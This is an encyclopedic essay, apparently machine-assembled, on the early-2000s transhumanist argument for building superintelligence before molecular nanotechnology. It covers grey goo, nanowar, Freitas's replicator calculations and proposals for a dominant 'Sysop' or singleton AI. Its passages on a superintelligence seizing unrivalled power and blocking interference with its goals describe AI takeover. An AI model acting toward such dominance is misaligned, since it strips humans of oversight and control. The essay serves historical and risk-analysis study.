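# Whether superintelligence should be developed before molecular nanotechnology

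## The two technologies and the question of which should come first

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which machines the size of molecules would build large objects by placing molecules precisely, and would also copy themselves. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Around 2000, a few transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits) expected both within a few decades and thought that either could wipe out humanity. Some of them argued that superintelligence should come first. They reasoned that if its makers gave it benevolent goals, it could protect people from nanotechnological weapons, whereas nanotechnology would offer little protection from a dangerous AI.

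### Building with molecules

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In the later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, he writes that all technology arranges atoms, and that the methods used so far, from chipping flint to machining aluminium for spaceships, arrange them crudely. A cutting tool removes trillions of metal atoms at a time without controlling where any single atom goes. Drexler called such methods bulk technology. Molecular technology would handle atoms and molecules individually.

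The assembler was the machine meant to do this. Chemists today mostly mix substances in solution and rely on random collisions to join molecules. An assembler would instead carry a molecule to a chosen spot and push it into place, using physical force to supply any energy the reaction needed. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this mechanosynthesis. Drexler expected it to be fast, because small things can move back and forth more quickly than large ones. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could swing about fifty million times as often. At a million strokes a second, it would be moving as slowly for its size as a person moving an arm once a minute. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to promote the field, compares the process to an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot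 arms, shrunk a million times and running a million times faster.

Drexler did not claim that assemblers could build everything that could exist. In the passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, he says that to copy itself an assembler would need raw materials, energy and other tiny machines to process them. It would also need instructions, perhaps coded as bumps along a polymer molecule, like the holes in punched paper tape, and a reader to turn the bumps into movements of the arm. Together these parts would make a replicator, whose polymer tape holds the instructions for building a second assembler, a second reader and a second tape.

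Most of the promise and most of the danger come from that last step, because the number of machines doubles with each round of copying. In 1986 Drexler described a replicator that takes a thousand seconds to copy itself. If nothing ran short, one such machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Materials or energy would run short at some point, and much of the technical argument about runaway replicators is about how soon.

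Writers around 2000 called the creation of the first working assembler "the assembler breakthrough" and expected events to move quickly after it. No one has built a working assembler yet. Meanwhile, the word "nanotechnology" has come to cover fine powders, coatings and other products made without assemblers, so the adjective "molecular" is needed to distinguish the technology based on them.

### Grey goo and nanowar

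The best-known danger of molecular nanotechnology is grey goo. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria", tougher than real ones and able to feed on almost anything, could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) preferred the term "global ecophagy" and described it more exactly as replicators turning the natural environment into copies of themselves worldwide. This could happen by accident or be done deliberately.

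Nanowar is war fought with replicating or non-replicating weapons made by molecular nanotechnology. It differs from an accident because governments, companies or terrorists choose it, so careful engineering of replicators does nothing to prevent it. The ordering argument has always relied on this second danger. Its most energetic advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence who was twenty years old at the start of 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described nanowar as "far more likely, and far more deadly" than a grey goo outbreak. He imagined powerful organisations developing the military uses at top speed, keeping them from everyone else, then turning to blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside tried to seize the machinery for themselves. He also admitted that he found the descent into nanowar hard to visualise and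 could find no account of the stages that nanotechnology would go through. His ranking of the two dangers is therefore a judgement about how armed organisations behave, without a worked-out scenario to support it.

Drexler's circle also considered deliberate abuse a greater danger than accidents. *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of the popular book *Unbounding the Future* hosted by the Foresight Institute, says the problem of accidents "seems manageable" and that abuse is the far greater one. Drexler went further in 2004. That June, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper on how to scale up molecular manufacturing safely, as Foresight's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) records. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, in Times Higher Education, he dismissed grey goo as "an obsolete distraction" but insisted that advanced nanotechnologies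 raise serious concerns. Dismissing grey goo does little to weaken the case for building superintelligence first, because a factory that never releases a replicator can still make weapons.

### Superintelligence, seed AI and friendliness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines superintelligence as any intellect that is far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from doing original science to dealing with others and judging wisely. It can be made of any material, so a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could all qualify. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community can do what no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either, because it is not one integrated mind and nobody can hold a conversation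 with it.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing. Those who wanted superintelligence first still expected nanotechnology to follow soon afterwards, when a superintelligence would already exist and might build it.

Yudkowsky's route to superintelligence was the seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use each gain to improve itself further until it surpasses human ability. The closest example he could cite in 2000 was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in game-playing and computer chip design. Yudkowsky considered other routes, including uploading, which means copying a particular person's brain into software that preserves their memory and personality, but he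 judged that AI would be much easier to speed up.

A superintelligence need not care about people. Bostrom's example is one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent to humanity and stay so. Bostrom argued that such goals would last because an agent judges possible changes to itself by its current goals. If it now wants people to flourish, it will not turn itself into something that wants them harmed. He limited the argument to minds with a definite top goal, which human beings may not have, and recommended building superintelligences with such a goal. The argument shows at most that a friendly machine would not choose to become unfriendly. Giving it the right goal to begin with is a separate problem, and Bostrom treated it as the main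 one.

*The Plan to Singularity* gave friendliness less prominence. In it, Yudkowsky worried that nervous directors might meddle with the machine by demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", and wrote that with nanotechnology coming he did not think "we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity humanity gets. (He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and people who worked to bring it about called themselves Singularitarians.) The argument was therefore at first a case for building almost any superintelligence soon, and the requirement that it be *friendly* came in a later, more careful version.

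Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper to mean a risk of human extinction or of another outcome that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. The term is broader than "failure" in *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky defined as an event that sterilises the earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. Permanent worldwide tyranny by one group would be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, but not a failure in Yudkowsky's sense.

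### Where the argument took shape

The surviving arguments from 1999 and 2000 come from the Extropians mailing list and *The Plan to Singularity*. The Extropians were a transhumanist group whose list, opened in 1991, attracted many of the people who later wrote about AI risk. Its members had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so when Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of ideas about AI risk for the forum LessWrong, he could republish only the posts he could find from 1998 onwards. Any earlier arguments on the list for developing superintelligence first are therefore mostly unavailable. The general idea is older than the list. Muehlhauser credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with arguing in 1988 that people may need to rush towards AI, despite its dangers, to use it against other threats to their existence.

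On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians, with 2010 as the target date for the project. The plan called for a nonprofit, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000 (it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013). Yudkowsky then added a note to the plan saying much of it was obsolete. He had wanted to start an open-source AI industry, but now thought a small private team might build a seed AI by itself.

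His own mailing list, SL4, began in 2001, too late to be where the argument started. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale on which he ranked people by the most advanced technology they could think about comfortably. Bostrom, who was at Oxford by 2003, brought the argument from this community into academic papers.

The main texts are these:

- **1986:** Drexler, *Engines of Creation*.
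- **1999:** exchanges about nanowar on the Extropians list, which Yudkowsky cited among the arguments that had convinced him.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*.
- **2002:** Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
- **2003:** Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- **2008:** Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
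- **2014:** Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors laid the argument out as a numbered proof. Put together from their writings, it runs as follows.

1. **Nanotechnology is likely to be catastrophic.** Once people have it, they will probably fight with it, and the fighting could kill most of humanity or everyone. For the threat itself see "How a superintelligence was meant to protect against nanotechnological weapons"; for how large it has to be, see "Adding up the risks of each order".
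2. **A friendly superintelligence could prevent that catastrophe.** See again "How a superintelligence was meant to protect against nanotechnological weapons".
3. **Nanotechnology could not do the same for AI, and may make matters worse.** Molecular machines do not make an AI's goals benevolent, and the computers they could build might let someone reach superintelligence by brute force. See "Why nanotechnology first was expected to make AI more dangerous" and, for the possibility that waiting helps, "Whether superintelligence becomes safer if it comes later".
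4. **Somebody will build superintelligence sooner or later.** Yudkowsky and Bostrom both use the phrase "sooner or later", and Bostrom concludes that humanity will probably have to take the gamble at some point whatever it does about nanotechnology. See "Adding up the risks of each order".
5. **People can influence the order.** Yudkowsky thought that money and talent could bring AI forward by enough years to matter. See "Whether anyone could change the order".

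If the first two premises are true, a superintelligence would be useful against nanotechnology, but it could still be too dangerous to build. The fourth premise is meant to answer that worry. If humanity will run the risk of superintelligence anyway, running it early adds no risk, provided that the risk is no greater early than late. The third premise only partly supports this condition. It gives a reason to think that superintelligence would be more dangerous after nanotechnology, but it doesn't account for what people might learn in the extra years about making an AI friendly. Without the fifth premise, somebody could accept the other four, conclude that superintelligence had better come first, and still have no reason to hurry, because the dates might be out of anyone's control.

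## How a superintelligence was meant to protect against nanotechnological weapons

The case for building superintelligence first begins with a guess about timing: people will have nanotechnological weapons some months before they have anything that can stop them. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, put numbers on this guess during an argument on the Extropians list with a member who signed himself den Otter. He used two measures of time. CRNS was the date on which a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate. NRNS was the time it would take once nanotechnology existed. His NRNS estimates were these:

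| Technology | Time after nanotechnology exists |
|---|---|
| Military replicators | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Active shields against grey goo | 1 year |
| Working lunar colony | 2 years |
| Uploading | 4 years |
| Uploading that leaves the brain intact, as an everyday service | about 6 years |
| Shields against military replicators | never |

The post gives no derivation for any of these figures. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky had said that he expected nearly everything Drexler wrote about to appear within a year of the first assembler, and the estimates look like a more detailed version of that expectation. They imply a nine-month gap in which someone could attack with military replicators before anyone had a shield against even ordinary grey goo. Spaceships would arrive three months into that gap, and a lunar colony would take another year and a half.

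The last row matters most and has the least support. Yudkowsky referred readers to a later post for his reasons and offered here only a general rule, that people always use technologies with military potential. That rule concerns how likely an attack is, not whether anyone could stop one. If he was right, waiting for a shield is pointless, and protection requires keeping people from building or using the weapons at all.

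In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reached a similar order of events by comparing the difficulty of attack and defence. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, which would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet. (Drexler called such a defence an active shield.) Bostrom therefore expected a "period of vulnerability" between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Governments would struggle to police nanotechnology during this period, because it needs neither the rare isotopes nor the large, recognisable factories that nuclear weapons need.

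He also warned that two states with nanotechnology might go to war even if the shield arrives first. Each might have overwhelming reasons to keep adding weapons, which he called arms race instability, and to strike first in a crisis, which he called crisis instability. A shield good enough to stop a terrorist's replicators would not necessarily stop such a war.

### From the first assembler to war

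To explain how the weapons would come into use, Yudkowsky supposed that Zyvex, a Texas firm working towards an assembler, succeeded in building one. The United States government would then confiscate the technology, unless Zyvex could hide it until the company was able to fight the government and win. Yudkowsky thought Zyvex was unlikely to manage this, since it would have to develop every application by itself and did not seem to have thought about military ones. The government might use the technology to conquer the world, or it might keep it secret. If the secret got out, another power might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Every scenario seemed to him to end "either in a dictatorship or in a nanowar".

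Nuclear weapons also went through a stage of secrecy and leaks, and no nuclear war followed. In a passage quoted by den Otter (1999) in *Re: IA vs. AI*, Yudkowsky had already explained why he did not expect the same luck with nanotechnology. He argued that once diamond-based nanotechnology is common, one person in a laboratory can go from a single working unit to a complete arsenal in hours. In his view, nothing restrains a first strike, there is no balance of power, and there are too many players. Nuclear deterrence relies on a small number of states whose arsenals take years to build and would partly survive an attack. With replicating weapons, a side can infer very little about a rival's current stock from what the rival had last week, and if it lets the rival move first, it may have nothing left to retaliate with.

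This reasoning doesn't fully fit the Zyvex story. If one government seizes the technology and keeps it secret, there is only one player, and the likely result is dictatorship. War among many players requires the technology to spread, through leaks or through other laboratories catching up. Bostrom thought it would spread, because most of the research leading to an assembler would already be in the open literature. Yudkowsky's argument needs a similar assumption to get from the confiscated prototype to the man in the laboratory.

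### How much warning there would be

The claim that an arsenal could grow in hours also depends on physics. In his paper on global ecophagy, Freitas, then a research scientist at Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast replicators could spread. He thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for commenting on drafts.

He estimated that the smallest replicator able to feed itself would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. Unchecked, a population with starting mass M₀ reaches M = M₀ × e^(t/τ) after time t, where τ is the copying time. Growing from the mass of one replicator to that of all the carbon in the biosphere means multiplying by about 7 × 10³², which takes 76τ, or a little over two hours. Covering the earth would take longer because the replicators also have to travel. Drifting on the wind from a single site, they would need about a month,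 but an attacker who released them at ten thousand evenly spaced sites would cut that to six hours.

Heat is a harder limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators gives off about 100 megajoules. Converting the whole biosphere, some 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, would then release about 5 × 10²³ joules, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. The shortest time for the last doubling is

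t = E / (P_out − P_sun)

where E is the heat released, P_out is the power that the earth radiates at a given temperature and P_sun is the power it receives from the sun. At an average surface temperature of 27°C the difference between the two powers is about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, so the last doubling takes nearly four months. Each earlier doubling in the heat-limited stage takes about half as long as the one after it, which brings the whole stage to about seven months. It begins when the replicators have consumed only 0.001% of the biosphere. If they keep the warming to about 4°C, roughly the point at which Freitas thought climatologists would notice immediately, they need about 20 months. Faster replicators run hotter and give themselves away sooner. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario he had examined early enough for a defence.

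The paper drew replies within days of reaching the Extropians list. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the numbers but attacked the conclusion. The figure of 100 megajoules came from Drexler, who had given it for designs in which saving energy was not a priority, but replicators built to escape notice would need to save energy. Land plants already use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, so Freitas was assuming that nanotechnology would be less efficient than plants. At 10 megajoules, the estimate of seven months falls to about three weeks, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules possible in principle. Finney also found the 20-month case absurd, because it supposes that the replicators eat the entire biosphere while trying not to attract attention.

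One of Freitas's scenarios leaves much less time. "Grey dust" would consist of airborne replicators that use sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air. From a single seed, they could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, leaving about three and a half hours between detection and darkness. Freitas proposed a million launches, each carrying 88 kilograms of machines that trail microscopic nets. These machines could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. That might still be soon enough, because after the sky goes dark the dust grows at a constant rate instead of doubling, and needs another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon. But the nets must already be at the launch sites when the dust appears.

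The heat limit offers reassurance about slow accidents but hardly matters for nanowar, because an enemy who wants to kill people has no need to consume the biosphere. Freitas calculated that about five trillion microscopic devices, weighing 42 grams in all, could kill a person in one second by drilling through their tissue. At that dose, a stockpile for the six billion people alive in 2000 would weigh about 250,000 tonnes. Building it would give off about as much heat as the sun delivers to the earth in a seventh of a second. If the attacker is willing to wait a day for each victim to die, the same formula gives about 0.14 grams a person, or less than 900 tonnes for everyone. Satellites monitoring the planet for warming would not detect the production of such a stockpile. As a defence, Freitas proposed keeping about 100 billion monitoring devices in every human body, enough to inspect each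 cell once a day and detect a one-milligram infection almost immediately.

### What a superintelligence would add

Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a plan for getting through the period of vulnerability with human institutions alone. Superintelligence is appealing in large part because that plan would be difficult to carry out. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and other laboratories are close behind. Responsible nations then agree to restrict the uses of assemblers and to monitor one another thoroughly. They put pressure on countries that refuse to join and, as a last resort, attack them before they have done anything violent. These measures have to work until reliable defences are in place, and a single breach could be fatal.

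In the same paper he gives two ways a superintelligence would help, one of which is that it could advise people on policy. In 2003 Bostrom explained that its advice would be good because it would be better than any human at judging which policies lead to which results. But the advice would help only if governments listened to it, and they often choose advisers for their loyalty.

His other suggestion was that a superintelligence would make nanotechnology advance much faster, which would shorten the time between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. By Yudkowsky's estimates, if everything happened ten times as fast, military replicators would arrive after nine days and shields against grey goo after five weeks, so the gap would fall from nine months to about 27 days. That would leave less time for things to go wrong, but the weapons would still come first. Yudkowsky also expected that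 there would never be a shield against military replicators, which he feared most, so faster progress alone would not help against them.

The superintelligence would also have to change the order of events, because Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could acquire the means of attack. It might do this by developing nanotechnology privately and finishing the shield before letting others have assemblers. If no shield is possible, it would have to stop others from making the weapons, which takes power over people as well as engineering skill.

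Both men wrote about this power in very general terms. In 2003 Bostrom listed advanced weaponry, "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", among the products of molecular manufacturing that a superintelligence would probably develop. He did not describe the weaponry, but inferred that it was possible from the general assumption that a superintelligence would do research far better than people. *The Plan to Singularity* called for a transhuman mind with "enough power to prevent catastrophe" and did not specify the means either.

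Yudkowsky's circle called this protector the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would be a friendly superintelligence that controlled matter the way an operating system controls a computer. People could do what they liked with what was theirs, but an attempt to build a weapon and use it on somebody else would fail, much as a program fails when it tries to write to another program's memory. Only the Sysop would have unrestricted use of molecular machines, so nobody would need to detect replicators or race a rival to build the shield. But nobody could overrule the Sysop, so a mistake in its goals might be permanent.

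Bostrom used the more general term "singleton" for a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He gave two examples, a friendly superintelligence and a democratic world government. Either would end the arms race between states, because it would have no rivals. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how capable a singleton would have to be to secure a long future, assuming that it was patient and alert to existential risks. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to the book, the threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence would be enough. Intelligence may therefore not be what humanity lacks. Supporters of developing superintelligence first thought that humanity was unlikely to unite in time, and that a superintelligence might unite it.

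The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later proposed a weaker guardian, the "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its designers would build in a strong reluctance to increase its own intelligence quickly. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including full superintelligence, until people understood them better, and then give up control. Because it could not be relied on to invent a perfect shield quickly, it would protect people mainly by stopping anyone from building assemblers, much like Bostrom's monitoring coalition but with a machine in charge. Its designers would have a less demanding task than the Sysop's, because they would not have to give a vastly superior mind exactly the right goals, but the plan would still require a single authority with power everywhere.

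### Who would control nanotechnology

A superintelligence would soon build nanotechnology itself, so who first controls nanotechnology depends on which of the two is developed first. In Yudkowsky's scenario where nanotechnology comes first, a company controls it, and then a government does. If superintelligence comes first, the superintelligence, or whoever it obeys, would control nanotechnology.

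A superintelligence that obeys a government brings back the dictatorship that Yudkowsky feared and gives the dictator a much more capable servant. In 2003, Bostrom warned against building a superintelligence that serves only its creators or the people who commissioned it. To protect everyone from nanotechnology, a superintelligence has to care about people in general, not just do what it is told.

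A friendly superintelligence must also be dominant to protect against nanotechnological weapons. If it had strong rivals, it could give good advice and design good shields, but it could not stop them from making weapons. A dominant superintelligence that wasn't friendly would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be unrivalled and able to block any attempt to interfere with its main goal. *Superintelligence 8* reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his review of Bostrom's book, questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A new superintelligence would own no factories and command no armies. Yudkowsky's picture of nanotechnology suggests that it could still gain power quickly, because if one person with an assembler can have an arsenal within hours, so can a superintelligence.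 By the same reasoning, anyone else who got hold of an assembler would also become a serious rival within hours.

Early advocates were more confident about achieving friendliness than they later became. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) recalls that in 2000, enthusiasts around the Singularity Institute thought Yudkowsky might solve the problem any day, but that over the years Yudkowsky grew more and more impressed by how hard it was. If a superintelligence is unlikely to be friendly, it is also unlikely to protect against nanotechnological weapons, and the case for hurrying to build one is much weaker, however dangerous nanotechnology may be.

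### AI that falls short of superintelligence

The argument leaves out the stages between having no superintelligence and having a complete one, though Yudkowsky knew there would be some. In his 1999 post he worried about people misusing AI and wondered whether any technology able to save the world would be able to blow it up two years earlier. He answered that a self-improving AI would jump sharply from less than human to far more than human intelligence. "With any luck", he wrote, the early stages would be too stupid to be a major threat, the final ones too clever for anyone to control, and those in between too brief to matter.

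*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which AI that can replace human researchers drives a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The paper lists the dangers this could bring, including engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, a newer name for much the same technology as molecular nanotechnology. By speeding up research, AI could cause some of these weapons to arrive before there is a friendly superintelligence to defend against them.

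Faster progress also leaves governments less time. The Forethought paper describes the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If several companies or states had fast AI and none of them was dominant, the 27-day gap worked out above would also shrink, but people would still have to manage it at ordinary human speed.

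A partly built shield could itself provoke a war. A nuclear state with an effective missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation, so a leading power that expects its rivals to acquire one may feel pressure to strike while it still has the advantage. An active shield against replicators could create the same pressure. A later superintelligence would not necessarily put things right, because a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country and then control the superintelligence as well. Nobody else could then use it to restore the old balance of power.

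This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the protecting superintelligence being fully capable when it arrives. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects nanotechnology to come so late in the technological explosion that preparing for it now has limited value. If so, superintelligence may well come before the first assembler without anyone arranging it, and pathogens and drones are the likelier dangers in the meantime. The paper also keeps a smaller version of the old argument for developing superintelligence first. When events move that quickly, getting a helpful kind of AI even a few months earlier might be enough to have it ready before the danger it is meant to deal with.

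### Hiding from replicators, and shields that people could build

Den Otter disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought a hostile superintelligence was more dangerous than replicators. Replicators are stupid, he wrote, and people can trick, avoid or destroy them. If replicators don't eat one another, people could surround a base with inactive machines that look like them. Molten rock or intense radiation might also keep them out. If there were nuclear strikes as well, a simple bunker in the Australian outback would be enough to protect people until they had used nanotechnology to grow a spaceship. He thought many people would die, but probably not everyone, whereas a hostile superintelligence would find a way round each defence and kill everybody.

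Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about deliberately designed weapons, not mindless goo. He thought such weapons were almost as hard to defend against as a superintelligence, and he saw no real difference between vaporising the planet and "toasting it to charcoal". He added that an AI might at least have a conscience. Den Otter had already argued that an AI would certainly have a will but need not have a conscience.

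Decoys and lava would stop a replicator that eats whatever it touches, but they would do less against an enemy who studies them and sends an improved design. On Yudkowsky's estimates, the first spaceships would come three months after the first military replicators, so the people in the bunker would have to hold out at least that long. But his remark about vaporising and toasting holds only if a nanowar would kill everyone. If a few thousand people survived underground or in space, humanity might recover, and the difference between the two dangers would be enormous. Neither man tried to estimate how likely that was.

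The other alternative to a superintelligent protector is a shield that people build themselves. Freitas made the most detailed case for one. He argued that defenders have three advantages while hostile replicators are still multiplying. They can build and position their machines in advance. They can concentrate on attacking, whereas the replicators must both copy themselves and hide. And wrecking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. Once the replicators stop multiplying and start destroying, only the first advantage remains in full. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators, continuous infrared observation of the earth by satellite, and a long research programme on countermeasures. Freitas and Ralph Merkle later added in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that trying to block nanotechnology research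 would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar case for a planetary immune system of tiny machines, pointing to how programmers keep computer viruses in check. Critics objected that such a system could attack the living things it was meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. Kurzweil answered that nobody would choose to live without an immune system for fear of autoimmune disease.

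Finney objected that Freitas's shield would come too late. To protect organisms other than bacteria, it would need about 10²¹ machines to enter every cell of those organisms roughly once a year and look for intruders. The machines would take up about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, which is manageable. But Finney thought the shield would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while an attacker would need only a replicator, even one less efficient than a plant. He wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over long before anyone finished the shield.

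His objection does not apply to everything on Freitas's list. Satellites and a moratorium do not require assemblers, so people could put both in place before the period of vulnerability begins. These measures would make accidents and slow ecophagy less dangerous whichever technology came first, but they would do much less about a government's stockpile of a few hundred tonnes. A shield against such a stockpile would raise the same problem whether people or a superintelligence built it. If one state owned the shield, the others would have reason to fear an attack they could not retaliate against. To share it, states would need the kind of agreement and inspection that Bostrom described in 2002, and they would need both before the weapons spread.

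## Why nanotechnology first was expected to make AI more dangerous

An assembler that could build weapons could also build computers, and Yudkowsky thought computers would be among the first things people made with it. Those who wanted superintelligence developed before nanotechnology came to see these computers as a danger in themselves. Someone with enough computing power might produce an AI by trying enormous numbers of candidate programs and keeping whatever worked, without learning why it worked. It would be hard to give benevolent goals to a machine that nobody understood, so a superintelligence built after nanotechnology would be riskier than one built before it. "Adding up the risks of each order" treats this difference as a number.

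### How much faster molecular computers would be

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler (1992) designed a mechanical computer whose signals are movements of tiny rods. One rod's position determines whether a second rod can slide past it, so the pair works as a switch, and enough switches make a processor. Drexler chose a mechanical design because he could analyse it more reliably than an electronic one, so he did not intend it to be the fastest possible computer.

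A 1999 review on the technology site Slashdot quotes his list of what seemed achievable. A logic gate would fill a cube about two nanometres across and switch in a tenth of a nanosecond. A processor would carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. A system the size of a sugar cube could shed about 100,000 watts of heat, as much as fifty electric kettles give off. At that power, the system would carry out 10²¹ instructions per second, which matches another entry on the list, a compact machine running at 10¹⁵ MIPS (million instructions per second).

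Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, a figure he thought was close to the maximum. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per synapse per second and about 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result down from 2.5 × 10¹⁷. His lower figure, 10¹⁴, came from Hans Moravec, who started with the computing a robot needs to find the edges in an image, a job the retina also does, and scaled it up to the whole brain. In 2005 Bostrom added a much higher estimate based on Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail.

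| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Brains that one sugar-cube computer could run |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 10 million |
| Bostrom, simulating each neuron | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 50 |

The last row may be too generous. Blue Brain was simulating columns of 10,000 neurons, and Bostrom's figure allows for about a million columns. But he counts 10¹¹ neurons in a brain, which would make ten million columns, so the sugar cube could run only about four such brains. Drexler's instructions and Bostrom's operations are also different units, so the ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, though an error of that size hardly matters in the first two rows. These are design calculations for a machine nobody has built, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

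The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 carried out 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Drexler's sugar-cube-sized computer would be nearly 700 million times as fast, a gap of about 29 doublings. Bostrom estimated that computer speed doubled every 12 to 18 months. If that trend lasted, conventional machines would catch up between 2027 and 2041, though he did not trust it beyond about 15 years. Yudkowsky thought in 2000 that nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010. If it had arrived by then, computing would have skipped at least 17 years of progress.

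The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* predicted that molecular electronics would eventually allow a trillionfold gain, with fierce competition to mass-produce the new devices. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already connected nanotechnology with AI in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined people assembling intelligent machines from trillions of tiny processors working in parallel.

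### Computing power in place of understanding

Bostrom's range shows that computing power can replace some knowledge of how the brain works. To match a brain using only 10¹⁴ operations per second, researchers would have to know how to swap a module of a thousand neurons for something simpler that does the same job. With 10¹⁷, they could simulate each neuron individually. They would still need to know the brain's learning rules and initial wiring, but not what each module does.

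Finding a mind by search would take even less knowledge. A search program creates many candidates, tests them, discards the worst, varies the best and repeats, much as natural selection does. Bostrom's figures imply that a litre of Drexler's processors could run between ten million and ten billion brain-sized candidates at once, although it would draw 100 megawatts.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky based a rescue plan on this, in case nanotechnology came first. Programmers would design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and wait for a computer fast enough to run it. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. His example was Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion chess moves a second to Kasparov's two, so he guessed it was about a billionth as smart. (The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions a second, but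 this doesn't affect his argument.) He did not know whether brute force could produce human intelligence as well as good chess, but he thought human evolution suggested it was worth trying. He considered designing such an AI in advance the most effective way to prepare for nanotechnology.

The plan's main appeal was speed. If the design was ready, superintelligence would follow almost as soon as someone built a nanocomputer. He estimated in 1999 that military replicators would take three months, so a prepared team might just finish first.

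But the team would need a nanocomputer. Yudkowsky expected to find one on the open market or to get one from Zyvex, whose staff he regarded as fellow transhumanists, and he advised Singularitarians to introduce themselves to the independent laboratories beforehand. This fits badly with his earlier prediction that the United States government would confiscate Zyvex's assembler. If it did, the government would control the nanocomputers the team needed to run its program.

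If nanocomputers went on sale, everyone else could buy them too. One of the plan's rules is to assume that at least one person in any large group will do the thing you are worried about. Some buyers would try to brute-force an AI without caring what its goals were, or without knowing how to choose them.

This became Yudkowsky's main concern after he gave up his earlier haste. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft of the chapter that appeared in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the minimum understanding needed to build AI falls as hardware improves. He rejected the idea that AI needs a fixed minimum of hardware. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding and an enormous amount of trial and error.

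More computing power reduces the minimum understanding needed to build an AI, but Yudkowsky saw no obvious reason for it to reduce the understanding needed to make that AI friendly. Faster computers therefore widen the dangerous range in which researchers know enough to build an AI but too little to make it friendly. Yudkowsky could accept researchers failing at both tasks or succeeding at both, but not building an AI and failing to make it friendly, an outcome he thought better hardware made easier.

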